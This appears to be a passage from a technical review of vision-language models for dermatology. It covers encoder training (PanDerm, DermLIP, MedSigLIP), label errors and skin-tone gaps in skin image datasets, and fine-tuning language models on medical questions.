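PanDerm's encoder is trained on pictures with half their patches hidden. It processes the visible patches, and a second network, the regressor, uses the result to predict features for the hidden ones. A CLIP model, the teacher, receives the whole picture and supplies the target features. The loss measures how far the encoder's features for visible patches and the regressor's predictions for hidden ones are from the teacher's features. Predicting the hidden part of a mole's border requires information about the colour and texture of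 the rest, so training favours an encoder that records them. After training, the developers discard the regressor and the teacher.

PanDerm relies on captions more than it appears to, because its teacher, the general-purpose model CLIP, learned from captioned web pictures. Yan and colleagues also tried two medical models as teachers: BiomedCLIP, trained on figures from biomedical articles, and MONET, a dermatology model. CLIP worked better, which they suggest is probably because the medical models had trained on too few skin pictures. PanDerm then outperformed CLIP. On this evidence, a skin encoder benefits from both broad visual training and many skin pictures.

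PanDerm's developers, Yan and colleagues, tested it on 28 benchmarks. On ten sets of skin lesions, mostly with linear probes, they compared it with two encoders trained on everyday pictures and one trained on skin pictures from search engines. They report an average lead over the next-best encoder of 8.0 points on clinical photographs, 5.1 on dermoscopic images and 0.9 on microscope images. The lead grew with the number of conditions, from 3.2 points with nine to 7.1 with 23 and 8.2 with 74. However, the sets with nine and 74 conditions are internal and named after MMT, a collection from Australian and New Zealand clinics that supplied about 29% of the pretraining pictures. Part of the lead may come from having trained on pictures of those clinics' patients, taken with their cameras. In a skin cancer study that HMP Global (2026) summarises, PanDerm performed about as well as physicians with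 three to ten years' experience.

### Captions from articles, videos and forums

MONET came earlier and used captions directly. Its developers trained a CLIP model on 105,550 dermatology pictures and texts from PubMed articles and textbooks, according to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*. They designed it to score how well a picture shows a concept doctors use in diagnosis, according to the University of Washington's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024). Researchers can use these scores to label large image collections automatically and to look for patterns in another model's mistakes.

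*Derm1M* raised the number of image-text pairs about tenfold. Its pairs contain only 403,563 different pictures, because each picture appears with two or three texts. YouTube lectures supplied 45.6% of the material. Software extracted still frames from them, transcribed the narration and paired frames with the words spoken around the same time. PubMed articles supplied 19.4%, medical forums 15.1%, and public datasets and teaching materials the rest.

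Every picture has one text that describes it and another that places its disease in an ontology, a tree of categories. For folliculitis, an infection of hair follicles, the path runs from inflammatory to infectious to bacterial disease. Four experts built a tree of 128 conditions, and a language model extended it to 371, with manual checks between rounds. The ontology texts may help with rare diseases, because a disease with few pictures shares most of its path with more common diseases. More than half the pictures also have a text that names visual signs.

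Derm1M trained several versions of DermLIP on these pairs with CLIP's loss. One version has the same type of image encoder and text length limit as a standard CLIP model, so comparing the two shows roughly what the dermatology data added. The figures below are average accuracies on four collections of skin pictures, each covering 5 to 113 diseases.

| Encoder | Zero-shot | Probe, 1% of labels | Probe, all labels |
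|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (general) | 29.4% | 51.2% | 72.3% |
| MONET | 40.0% | 53.0% | 75.3% |
| DermLIP, same encoder type as CLIP | 56.1% | 57.0% | 77.2% |
| PanDerm, base size | – | 50.1% | 74.7% |
| DermLIP, starting from base PanDerm | 58.8% | 58.6% | 79.3% |
| PanDerm, large size | – | 56.7% | 80.2% |

Dermatology training nearly doubled zero-shot accuracy but added only 4.9 points to the accuracy of the probe trained on all labels. General CLIP's features therefore already contained much of the information needed to separate these diseases, and it mainly lacked a link between that information and the diseases' names. This helps explain why training only a connecting layer worked to some extent for SkinGPT-4. On the hardest collection, with 113 conditions, the probe gained more, rising from 40.7% to 51.0%, so the general encoder seems to miss finer distinctions.

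The base PanDerm encoder gained 4.6 points from contrastive training when the probe had all the labels, and 8.5 when it had 1% of them. An encoder seems to learn partly different things from captions and from masked pictures. The paper says DermLIP had the best overall results at every amount of labelled data, but the large PanDerm, a bigger network that never trained on Derm1M's captions, beat it when all labels were available. Because the two networks differ in size, this result does not show that captions are unnecessary.

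The Derm1M team also credits longer text. Most CLIP models cut captions off at 77 tokens, but some DermLIP versions accept 256. With the same type of image encoder, replacing a 77-token biomedical text encoder with a 256-token one raised zero-shot accuracy on the 113 conditions from 27.4% to 31.3%. But it lowered accuracy on seven types of lesion in dermoscopic images from 66.5% to 52.4%, and the average over all four collections fell. Since the average text in Derm1M has 41 tokens, length may matter less than the choice of text encoder. *MAKE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gets around the token limit by using a language model to split long descriptions into short texts and matching each to relevant parts of the picture.

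DermLIP's results depend heavily on where the pictures come from. When the Derm1M team used pictures to search for their matching texts, the best DermLIP ranked the right text in its top ten for 60.0% of held-out pictures from the team's own collection and 20.2% of pictures from an outside collection. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) tested frozen encoders with linear probes and found that DermLIP's score fell from 0.52 on familiar data to 0.36 on SCIN, a collection of photographs from the public. Derm1M includes pictures from SCIN, so training on such pictures evidently did not make the features carry over from one collection to another.

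The extra data made little difference to how well the model recognised visual signs. DermLIP's average AUC on this task was 73.1%, 1.1 points above MONET's, and the two models were level on seven signs used to assess melanoma. MONET's image encoder is larger, which may have offset some of DermLIP's advantage in data.

### A broad encoder against skin encoders

Google's MedSigLIP covers several specialties. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, its developers further trained SigLIP, which has 400 million parameters, on more than 33 million medical pictures and texts. To preserve its general abilities, they kept the original web data in the training mix and gave the medical data a weight of only 2%.

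About 98% of the medical pairs are patches of tissue under a microscope. Skin accounts for 53,096 pairs, or 0.16%, and their texts come from labels, not from clinicians' descriptions. If training drew evenly from the medical pairs, about one training example in 31,000 was a skin picture. The developers may well have balanced the specialties differently, but skin was still a small part of the training.

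Even so, a probe on MedSigLIP's features reached an AUC of 0.881 on 79 skin conditions, against 0.843 for one on Derm Foundation, Google's earlier skin encoder. *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) describes Derm Foundation as an older type of network, trained first on image-text pairs and then on labelled skin pictures. In pathology, where MedSigLIP had 32.6 million training patches, its probes averaged 0.878, against 0.897 for Google's specialised encoder. The amount of specialty data therefore does not determine which encoder is better. The skin result is less impressive because Google picked the 79 conditions for also appearing among MedSigLIP's training labels. The comparison also leaves out the original SigLIP, so it cannot show how much of the 0.881 came from medical training.

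Wang and colleagues compared MedSigLIP with PanDerm by fitting linear probes to both on five skin datasets:

| Dataset (number of classes) | MedSigLIP accuracy | PanDerm accuracy | MedSigLIP F1 | PanDerm F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt (14) | 57.2% | 59.0% | 30.1% | 57.9% |
| eSkinHealth (24) | 65.4% | 60.6% | 42.5% | 59.8% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (20) | 66.3% | 64.9% | 66.9% | 64.9% |
| SD-260 (260) | 75.4% | 72.1% | 60.1% | 60.2% |
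| PAD-UFES-20 (6) | 76.0% | 74.2% | 66.2% | 65.0% |

MedSigLIP leads in accuracy on four datasets, by 1.4 to 4.7 points, but PanDerm leads in F1 on three, by a wide margin on two. Accuracy depends mostly on common diseases, whereas an F1 score averaged equally over classes gives rare diseases as much weight as common ones. If both F1 scores were averaged this way, MedSigLIP's probe did well on common conditions and badly on rare ones in Derm7pt and in eSkinHealth, a collection of neglected tropical diseases from West Africa. But a 28-point gap in F1 is odd when accuracy is nearly equal, so the two F1 scores may have been averaged differently.

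MedSigLIP had a clear advantage because PAD-UFES-20 was in its training data. It also accepts larger pictures than PanDerm's 224 by 224 pixels, which could account for some of its lead in accuracy. A broad medical encoder seems able to roughly match a specialised one on common skin diseases, but the specialised one may still be safer for rare ones.

MedSigLIP and DermLIP also perform similarly when there are no labels to fit a probe. MedSigLIP's accuracy averaged 33.6% over four of these datasets, compared with 34.5% for DermLIP and 31.2% for BiomedCLIP. All three do much worse than probes fitted on full training sets, so a probe is the better choice for anyone who has labelled pictures. Wang and colleagues found that the complete MedGemma model did even worse than its own encoder on the same label-free task.

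### What the features leave out

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and DermLIP's smaller encoder summarises it in 512. Most of the discarded detail is useless, such as the exact position of each pore. Contrastive training preserves whatever helps to match a picture with its caption, whether or not it matters medically. For example, DermLIP can find rulers, hair and ink marks in dermoscopic images, which helps with checking a dataset but not with diagnosing a mole. According to a laboratory page from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2026), models trained only on image-text pairs mainly learn how a whole picture corresponds to a text, and not its fine detail.

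This is a particular problem for lesions that look almost alike. A linear probe gives a picture the score w · u + c, where the list of weights *w* and the constant *c* come from fitting. The difference between its scores for lesions A and B is therefore

w · (u_A − u_B)

If two images have almost the same features, their scores will be almost the same too, unless the weights are very large. Large weights also magnify any shift in the features caused by lighting or camera angle. An early melanoma and an unusual mole may differ only in a faint irregularity in the pigment, and two photographs of the same mole in different light may differ more than that.

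PanDerm was fine-tuned to detect whether a skin lesion had changed between dermoscopic images taken a few months apart. On the main dataset, its AUC was 0.596 with unprocessed images and 0.706 after software had aligned the images, removed hair and dark corners, and outlined the lesion. Even after training on over two million skin images, the encoder could not filter out these distractions by itself. The AUC reached 0.840 for lesions that later proved malignant, perhaps because they had changed more.

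Higher resolution recovers some of the detail, but only when the lesion is in focus and the encoder has learned to use the extra pixels. Google released MedSigLIP for images of 448 by 448 pixels, and the version inside MedGemma has the same weights but takes 896 by 896. Google reports that many medical tasks worked reasonably well at 448. On chest X-rays, MedSigLIP at that size beat an older encoder that used 1,280 by 1,280 pixels, with an average zero-shot AUC of 0.844 against 0.824, although the older encoder was better at finding pneumonia and fluid around the lungs.

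The type of picture also matters. An encoder trained only on clinical photographs has had little exposure to the signs that dermoscopy reveals. PanDerm's training data mixes image types to address this. Still, some features carry over surprisingly far. *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution* found that Derm Foundation's features transferred effectively, without further training, to photographs of the inside of the mouth.

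Researchers in 2026 have tried to combine the methods or replace the contrastive loss. *A Vision-Language Foundation Model for Zero-shot Clinical Collaboration* describes DermFM-Zero, a model from PanDerm's developers that uses both masked pictures and contrastive training. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology* joins the features of several contrastive and self-supervised encoders, on the reasoning that each contributes something different. *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* introduces MedMLIP, which trains the image encoder against a frozen language model that generates text. The encoder's features were also useful to a language model other than the one used in training. Moving from chest X-rays to a more varied set of 300,000 biomedical pairs raised accuracy on two radiology question sets by 4.8 and 3.7 points. It is not yet known whether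 the method would help with skin images.

Lu and colleagues instead kept a general CLIP encoder frozen in SkinCLIP-VL and trained other parts of the model. It reached a balanced accuracy (the average sensitivity over all classes) of 88.7% on eight types of lesion in dermoscopic images, compared with 80.7% for MedCLIP, a medical contrastive model. SkinCLIP-VL also had a large language model and used patient details such as age and the lesion's location, so the difference is weak evidence about the encoders themselves. The result does show that a general encoder can support good results on a short list of lesions, which requires few of the finer distinctions needed to tell apart a hundred or more diseases.

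## Labels, clinicians' notes and missing patients in the training data

Every training method described so far, except filling in hidden patches, depends on words somebody attached to a picture, such as a diagnosis, a caption or a doctor's note. Mistakes in those words pass into the model, and they can go unnoticed because researchers usually test the model against words from similar sources.

### Who confirmed the diagnosis

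Skin collections differ greatly in the evidence behind their diagnoses.

| Collection | Size | Basis of the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) | 656 photographs | Histopathology |
| HAM10000 | 10,015 dermoscopic images | Histopathology, microscopy of living skin, follow-up or expert consensus |
| SCIN | 5,033 cases photographed by patients | Opinions of one to three dermatologists |
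| Fitzpatrick17k | 16,577 photographs | Captions in two web atlases |
| DermNet | 18,856 photographs in SkinGPT-4's training set | Web atlas |

*Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022) introduced DDI as the first public image collection with both biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and a range of skin tones. But doctors rarely biopsy a rash they recognise, so such a collection will contain few ordinary rashes.

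Researchers have trained and tested many VLMs on Fitzpatrick17k. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024) points out that nobody confirmed the dataset's diagnoses by histopathology or any other means. Estimates of its error rate range from 3.4% to 32%. The lower figure comes from the dataset's creators, who had two board-certified dermatologists check 504 of the images. The dermatologists judged 3.4% to be mislabelled, but they found only 69.0% clearly diagnostic of the labelled disease.

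The higher figure comes from Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025), in *CleanPatrick*. They asked online workers with some medical knowledge whether each label was "clearly wrong", and combined the votes with a statistical model that gave more weight to reliable voters. The crowd judged 5,346 labels wrong, or 32%. Three experienced dermatologists then checked 400 pictures and agreed with the crowd on 67%. The dermatologists agreed only weakly with one another, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 32% is close to the 31% of pictures that the earlier dermatologists did not find clearly diagnostic, so the crowd may have rejected many correct labels on pictures that show the disease poorly.

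Duplicates give a more direct view of the errors. Abhishek and colleagues found 1,425 pairs of pictures in Fitzpatrick17k that software rated as almost identical, and a human reviewer confirmed 98% of them as duplicates. In 93 pairs the two copies had different diagnoses. In 803 pairs they had different Fitzpatrick skin types, and in 199 of these the types were more than one step apart. Some mistakes arose in copying. *GIST* (2023) reports pictures whose label in Fitzpatrick17k differs from the one on DermaAmin, the atlas they came from. (Gröger and colleagues list that atlas as DermNet, apparently by mistake.)

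Labels that record opinions depend on who gave them. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* compared three dermatologists who had each reviewed the same 78 SCIN cases. One dermatologist's first-choice diagnosis matched the joint first choice of the other two only 28.6% of the time, although the dermatologist's list of diagnoses overlapped with at least one colleague's in 74.4% of comparisons. These cases were harder than the SCIN average. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) reports that panels of three disagreed completely on 40.7% of cases photographed in clinics, but the patient counts printed beside the percentages imply about 22%. The true rate is therefore uncertain, though high in either case.

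Experts also disagree about individual signs. *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024) compared how four dermatologists marked seven dermoscopic signs in 204 images. Among three of them, any two differed on at most one sign in 74% to 78% of images. For pairs that included the fourth, the figure was 47% to 52%. A model trained on one expert's labels also learns that expert's habits. When the team trained an AI tool on one dermatologist's marks and again on a consensus, the consensus version found a particular sign in 28 images where the other version did not, and the reverse happened in six.

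### How wrong labels distort a score

Suppose a test consists of 100 pictures, each labelled either melanoma or mole, and ten of the labels are wrong. A model that diagnoses every picture correctly will score 90%, because it disagrees with the ten wrong labels. If the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the labelling mistakes, its measured accuracy is

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)ec

where *a* is the true accuracy, *e* is the share of wrong labels and *c* is the chance that a wrong answer happens to match a wrong label. With only two possible answers, c = 1. A model that is right 80% of the time then scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, so a true gap of 20 points between the two models shrinks to 16. On Fitzpatrick17k, a perfect model would score 96.6% if the lower estimate of the error rate is right and about 68% if the higher one is.

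Labelling mistakes that follow a pattern are worse. If 20 of the 100 pictures show dark but harmless moles mislabelled as melanoma, the perfect model scores 80%. Another model that has learned to call such moles melanoma, and makes ten mistakes on the other pictures, scores 90%. It ranks above the perfect model although it is right about only 70 pictures.

Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, found a pattern of this kind in SKINCON, the set of visual signs that SkinGPT-4's developers used for their first round of training. They compared pictures of the same disease on light skin (types I and II) and dark skin (types V and VI). The odds that annotators had marked erythema were 0.17 times as high on dark skin. For example, if they marked it in 60% of the pictures of a disease on light skin, that ratio implies they marked it in about 20% of those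 on dark skin. The odds that they had marked abnormally dark and abnormally pale patches were 6.2 and 4.5 times as high on dark skin, respectively. Papules and scale, which do not depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

Redness is harder to see on dark skin, where it often looks violet or dusky, so the annotators probably missed some of it. The difference in pigment may be partly real, because inflammation more often leaves colour changes on darker skin. Li and colleagues looked for the missed redness in a second set of descriptions, SkinCAP, but could not confirm it. They had only 109 usable images, and the dermatologists who wrote the SkinCAP descriptions had worked from the same photographs.

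Whatever the cause of this pattern, a model that Li and colleagues trained on these labels repeated it on new pictures, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for erythema, although they did not give it anyone's skin type. Such a model could underrate inflammation on dark skin and still score well against SKINCON.

### What a doctor's note adds and leaves out

Doctors write notes to record a visit and plan treatment, and most of what they need to record is not in any photograph. Here is an invented note of the kind that might accompany a picture of a patch on a shin:

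| Line of the note | Visible in the picture? |
|---|---|
| Man of 54, works on a dairy farm | No |
| Left shin, eight months, itches at night | The shin perhaps, the rest no |
| Hydrocortisone for three weeks, no better | No |
| Red, scaly plaque with a raised edge | Yes |
| 4 cm across | Only next to a ruler |
| Not tender, no swollen glands in the groin | No |
| Scraping grew a fungus | No |
| Terbinafine cream, review in four weeks | No |

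Only one of the eight lines describes what a camera would record. The doctor has also left out many visible details, such as the scratch marks, the normal skin around the patch and the absence of an ulcer, because a colleague would take them for granted or not need them.

If a team trains a VLM to produce this note from the picture, the loss counts every word, whether or not the picture shows it. Take the word "itches", and suppose that 60% of the notes for similar pictures mention itching. The average loss for stating or not stating it is

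−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to stating it. This is lowest at p = 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the true frequency. But software that always picks the most probable continuation will then claim that the patch itches every time, including for the 40% of patients who do not itch. The same goes for a negative scraping, a failed cream or an eight-month history. The model has learned its training data correctly, and it still reports things it has no way of knowing. Since the notes seldom mention scratch marks, it also learns to leave those out.

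Radiology reports can refer to earlier scans, which causes a well-known problem when a model is trained on single scans. Radiologists compare a new scan with an old one and write that a shadow is "unchanged". A model trained on only the new scan and its report can learn to write "unchanged" about a patient who has never had a scan before.

There is less direct evidence in dermatology. In the ablation study by Zhou and colleagues, the model trained only on diagnoses and doctors' descriptions attributed the actinic keratosis to excess sebum, the skin's natural oil, which is a cause that a photograph cannot show. But this is a single answer, and the idea could just as easily have come from Llama's general pretraining. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports a hallucination rate of 17.8% for SkinGPT-4, mostly about physical artifacts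 in the picture and parts of the body. Those are largely misreadings of what is visible, so the figure does not measure how often the model invents a patient's history.

Even captions written for a picture can describe what the writer expected to find. Li and colleagues searched SkinCAP's captions for mentions of redness and had to exclude sentences about the disease in general. They also warn that the dermatologists, who proposed a diagnosis while writing the captions, may have mentioned redness because the disease usually involves it.

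An obvious remedy is to give the model the patient's history, such as age, symptoms and earlier treatment, along with the picture, and train it to produce only the visible findings and the diagnosis. This would also supply information that doctors rely on. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* argues that the lack of history, including how fast a lesion has changed, probably limits the accuracy of models that receive only images.

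Such details do not always improve a model's answers, however. The SCIN comparison measured how often a model's first choice was on a dermatologist's list. Adding the patient's details raised that share from 43.2% to 50.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but lowered it from 55.1% to 50.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Neither model had any disclosed medical fine-tuning, and 78 cases are too few to draw firm conclusions from differences of this size.

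### Text written by other models

Few hospitals can release notes, and dermatologists' time is expensive, so developers increasingly have a general model write the training text. Ru and colleagues did this for DermoGPT with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each picture, Gemini described the lesion's structure, translated the description into standard terms, and then reasoned from those terms to a diagnosis. These texts, together with questions built from the diagnoses, gave 772,675 training and test items for 211,243 pictures.

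One advantage of machine-written descriptions over doctors' notes is that they should contain less information from touching the patient or taking a history, because the model has access to neither. But the model can still add features that usually accompany a disease when the picture doesn't show them, particularly if it is given the diagnosis beforehand. If Gemini misses redness on dark skin, DermoGPT is trained to reproduce a description that omits it. When one model describes hundreds of thousands of pictures, its tendencies can look like a consensus.

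Revising all the training text line by line would take far longer than revising the test set, where specialists revised 3,600 reference answers about 900 pictures in this way. Errors that DermoGPT shares with Gemini should therefore lower its score on these answers, which makes the test more informative than one with machine-written references. The test still depends on Gemini for grading, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model of the same family, compares the answers with the references. Ru and colleagues also tried other models as graders and had people check the grades.

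Other uses of software carry less risk. GPT-4 polished and translated the SkinCAP captions, which dermatologists then checked. For SkinMap, a system for surveying collections of skin images, software filled fixed sentence templates with each picture's recorded details. A template does not invent signs, but it repeats any error in the label and gives the model no information beyond the label.

### Who and what is missing

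*A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, the study behind SkinMap, examined 1,135,082 different images from 29 public collections. *Nature Communications* has since published it. The University Hospital of Basel is testing a clinical use, according to Gesund.at's news item *KI erkennt nur, was sie kennt* (4 December 2026).

| Group | Share of pictures | Estimated share of dermatology patients worldwide |
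|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick types V and VI | 5.8% | 43.8% |
| Children under 18 | 3.0% | 31.2% |

Most of the pictures came from North America, western Europe and Australia. The shares by skin type are estimates, because fewer than 3% of the pictures came with a recorded skin type and the team predicted the rest with linear probes on SkinMap's features. On 150 test cases, five dermatologists agreed more with these predictions than with one another. The predictions would have to be very wrong to account for the whole gap between 5.8% and 43.8%.

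Adding more pictures has not filled the gaps. The team measured the novelty of each year's pictures by their average distance from earlier pictures in SkinMap's features, and compared it with the distance for a random resample of the earlier pictures. More than a million pictures were added between 2017 and 2025, but most were little more novel than the resample. The exception was 2024, when a large set of crops from whole-body photography appeared. This measure can miss differences that SkinMap's encoders do not capture, but a count of diseases also suggests that the gaps remain. The number of diseases shown on light skin kept growing, while the number shown on skin types V and VI stayed close to zero.

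The study also found gaps in nail disease, in children's skin disease on dark skin and in many rare diagnoses. Common moles and tumours on light skin fill the densest regions. Some datasets overlap so heavily that training on one and testing on another is hardly an external test. SkinCAP overlaps this way with both Derm1M and Fitzpatrick17k.

When researchers divide a small set of images by disease and skin type, very few remain in each group. *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022) reports 96 pictures of type VI skin across seven diseases in Fitzpatrick17k, with between 7 and 23 for each disease. If a test set held seven pictures of a disease, one changed answer would move the accuracy for that disease by 14 percentage points.

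Neglected tropical diseases, a group of infections such as leprosy that mainly affect poor communities, rarely appear in image collections from rich countries. The West African collection eSkinHealth is one of the few datasets that can be used to test models on them.

A label that gives only a diagnosis, such as "eczema", does not record whether the eczema is mild or severe, or whether bacteria have also infected it. SkinGPT-4's developers acknowledged both gaps in their data, and most public collections also label each picture with a single diagnosis. Abhishek and colleagues found that some pictures in Fitzpatrick17k show several people, so a reader cannot tell whose diagnosis the label records.

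### Accuracy on light and dark skin

AI models from 2022 did worse on dark skin and uncommon diseases when tested on DDI, an image set whose diagnoses were confirmed from tissue samples. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* found that dermatologists also did worse on these images, which matters for training because dermatologists supply many of the labels. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher on skin types I to III than on types IV to VI.

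Recent VLMs also perform differently across skin tones. *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on 324 biopsy-confirmed images. For melanoma, the model's sensitivity, specificity and accuracy were all significantly lower on skin types III to VI than on types I and II. OpenAI released ChatGPT-4o in May 2024, so current models may perform differently. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* reports that SkinGPT-4's diagnostic accuracy differed by 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin, and its usefulness to patients by 0.15.

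A small early test suggests one way skin colour can mislead a model. In *Assessing the Utility of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cirone, Akrout and colleagues (2024) digitally darkened a harmless mole and changed nothing else. Both GPT-4 Vision and LLaVA, an open VLM, then called it melanoma. The test used only three images per prompt, but it changed one property at a time, which is not possible when comparing different patients.

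Results on Fitzpatrick17k are less consistent. The table gives scores by skin type for *Skin-R1* (2025), a dermatology VLM, and for an ordinary classifier that Abhishek and colleagues trained on a cleaned version of the collection. The two rows come from different tasks, so scores can be compared only within each row.

| | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-R1 | 52.5% | 46.3% | 54.9% | 54.2% | 49.2% | 48.3% |
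| Classifier | 21.7% | 21.1% | 23.7% | 28.6% | 32.1% | 26.0% |

Skin-R1 did worst on type II, and the classifier did better on types V and VI than on types I and II. The pictures of each skin type show a different mix of diseases, and a group with more cases of an easily recognised disease will score higher, so these results do not show that dark skin is easier to read. A fair comparison has to hold the disease constant, as Li and colleagues did for the visual signs. The skin type labels also add noise, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that researchers have questioned how repeatable the Fitzpatrick scale is.

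### Attempts at repair

Software is much better at finding duplicate images than wrong labels. In Gröger and colleagues' benchmark, the best method reached an AUC of 0.92 for near-duplicates but only 0.58, little better than guessing, for wrong diagnoses. Li and colleagues had similar trouble detecting redness that annotators had missed. Their three detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.65, while a lookup of how often SKINCON marks redness for each disease scored 0.72 without using the images. Two of the detectors flag a label when it differs from a trained model's prediction. If the model has learned to miss redness on dark skin, its prediction matches the faulty label and the detector doesn't flag it. Li and colleagues recommend describing how redness looks on dark skin in the annotators' guidelines and checking labels separately for each group of patients.

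In the 2022 study, fine-tuning on DDI closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. This is the clearest reported success for skin tone, and it came from real pictures with reliable labels. However, *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* describes DDI as too small to make models work for all skin types. DDI also records three broad groups instead of six types, so a shortage of type VI could go unnoticed within the darkest group.

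*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) tries to build fairness into the training of a VLM. Its developers compared models by their accuracy on the skin type each handled worst, using 3,333 Fitzpatrick17k pictures of ten common diseases. SkinGPT-R1's lowest accuracy was 41.4%, on type I. MedGemma 1.5's was 28.1% and that of LLaVA-Med, another medical VLM, was 9.8%, both on type VI. The developers credit their fairness-aware design, but SkinGPT-R1 is also the only dermatology specialist of the three, which alone could raise its accuracy on every skin type. A version of SkinGPT-R1 without the fairness component would be a better comparison.

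Other teams generate pictures of disease on dark skin and add them to the training set. *Improving dermatology classifiers* tried this in 2022 for the seven diseases with so few type VI pictures, and *DermDiff* (2025) applies the idea to tumours. But the generator must use the same scarce pictures to learn how a disease looks on dark skin. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites evidence that image generators underrepresent darker skin and can produce pictures unreliable for diagnosis.

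Taking new photographs avoids that problem. University of Basel's *AI supported dermatology now for darker skin tones too* describes the PASSION project, in which researchers collected photographs of skin disease on dark skin to help diagnose children in Africa. Up to 87% of children in rural areas there have untreated skin disease, and many countries have fewer than one dermatologist per million people. That shortage is the main reason to want such a tool, but it also leaves few local specialists to label the photographs.

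## Training the language model on medical questions and answers

SkinGPT-4 uses Llama with its weights unchanged, so the language model could use only what it had already learned about skin. Most later teams also train the language model, using pictures paired with questions and reference answers. This training can teach a model to describe lesions in dermatologists' terms and to weigh one sign against another, but it also changes weights that the model uses for all its other tasks.

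### What the answer loss rewards

The loss has the same form as the one for SkinGPT-4's connecting layer, with the tᵢ now standing for the tokens of the reference answer:

L = − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | v, q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only the answer, as Lu and colleagues specify for SkinCLIP-VL, so the model gets no credit for predicting the question.

The training loss counts every token of the answer equally, whether or not it depends on the picture. Suppose a reference answer has 20 tokens, of which 19 are stock wording ("The most likely diagnosis is …") and one names the disease. If training raises the probability of each stock token from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss falls by 19 × log(0.9/0.5) = 11.2. If the model also learns to recognise the disease, raising the probability of the right name from 0.2 to 0.8, the loss falls by another log(0.8/0.2) = 1.4. About 89% of the improvement therefore comes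 from wording that the model can learn without the picture. If the model has learned the wording but the probability of the right name is still 0.2, the name accounts for nearly half of the remaining loss, so longer training does push the model more towards recognising the disease.

The loss also does not account for how serious a mistake is. It penalizes a model that prefers "eczema" where the reference has "atopic dermatitis", a common form of eczema, as if the model had named the wrong disease. Confusing "benign" with "malignant" adds no more to the loss than choosing an unexpected adjective.

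Wang and colleagues provide evidence that this is an inefficient way to teach diagnosis. They fine-tuned MedGemma on five skin datasets and compared it with linear probes trained on the same images using MedGemma's own image encoder. The probes, which learn only to separate diseases, were more accurate on all five datasets, by 5 to 36 percentage points. On 20 diseases from Fitzpatrick17k, the probe reached 66.3% and the fine-tuned model 47.3%. The result is consistent with the arithmetic above, though other differences in training may have contributed. However, the fine-tuned model had a higher F1 score on the West African collection eSkinHealth, at 56.2% against 42.5%.

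### Low-rank adaptation

Changing every weight of a large language model takes a lot of memory, so most teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A single table of weights W in a model like SkinGPT-4's Llama can have 5,120 × 5,120 = 26,214,400 entries. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, together called an adapter:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

A has r rows and 5,120 columns, and B has 5,120 rows and r columns, where r is the rank. The fixed number α scales the change. At rank 16, the adapter has 2 × 16 × 5,120 = 163,840 entries, or 0.6% as many as W. B usually starts at zero, so the adapter doesn't change the model's answers until training begins.

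Matrix A reduces an incoming list of 5,120 numbers to 16, and matrix B expands those 16 into a correction to W's output. The correction can therefore vary in only 16 independent ways, but its size is not restricted. A single strong correction could make "psoriasis" more likely in every answer.

Rank made little difference when Wang and colleagues tuned MedGemma for Fitzpatrick17k. The best accuracy was 46.1% at rank 4, 47.3% at rank 8 and 47.0% at rank 16. The learning rate and α mattered more, and a poor combination of the two at rank 4 reduced accuracy to 35.6%. They also stored the unchanged weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, which cuts the memory for four billion weights from about 8 GB to 2 GB.

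### From captions to textbook reasoning

LLaVA-Med, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2023, set an early pattern. They first trained its connecting layer on captions from PubMed articles, then trained the language model on dialogues that GPT-4 had written from such captions without being given the images. A dialogue about a photograph could therefore contain only what the text mentioned and what GPT-4 added from general knowledge. LLaVA-Med is now mostly a baseline for newer models.

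SkinVL (2025) applies a similar design to skin. According to Wang and colleagues, its training data included about 10,000 captioned images and 27,000 question-and-answer pairs from textbooks, as well as Fitzpatrick17k. Yet in their test, SkinVL named the right disease for only 10.1% of Fitzpatrick17k pictures, compared with 5% for guessing among the 20 diseases. A probe on SkinVL's encoder reached 58.9%.

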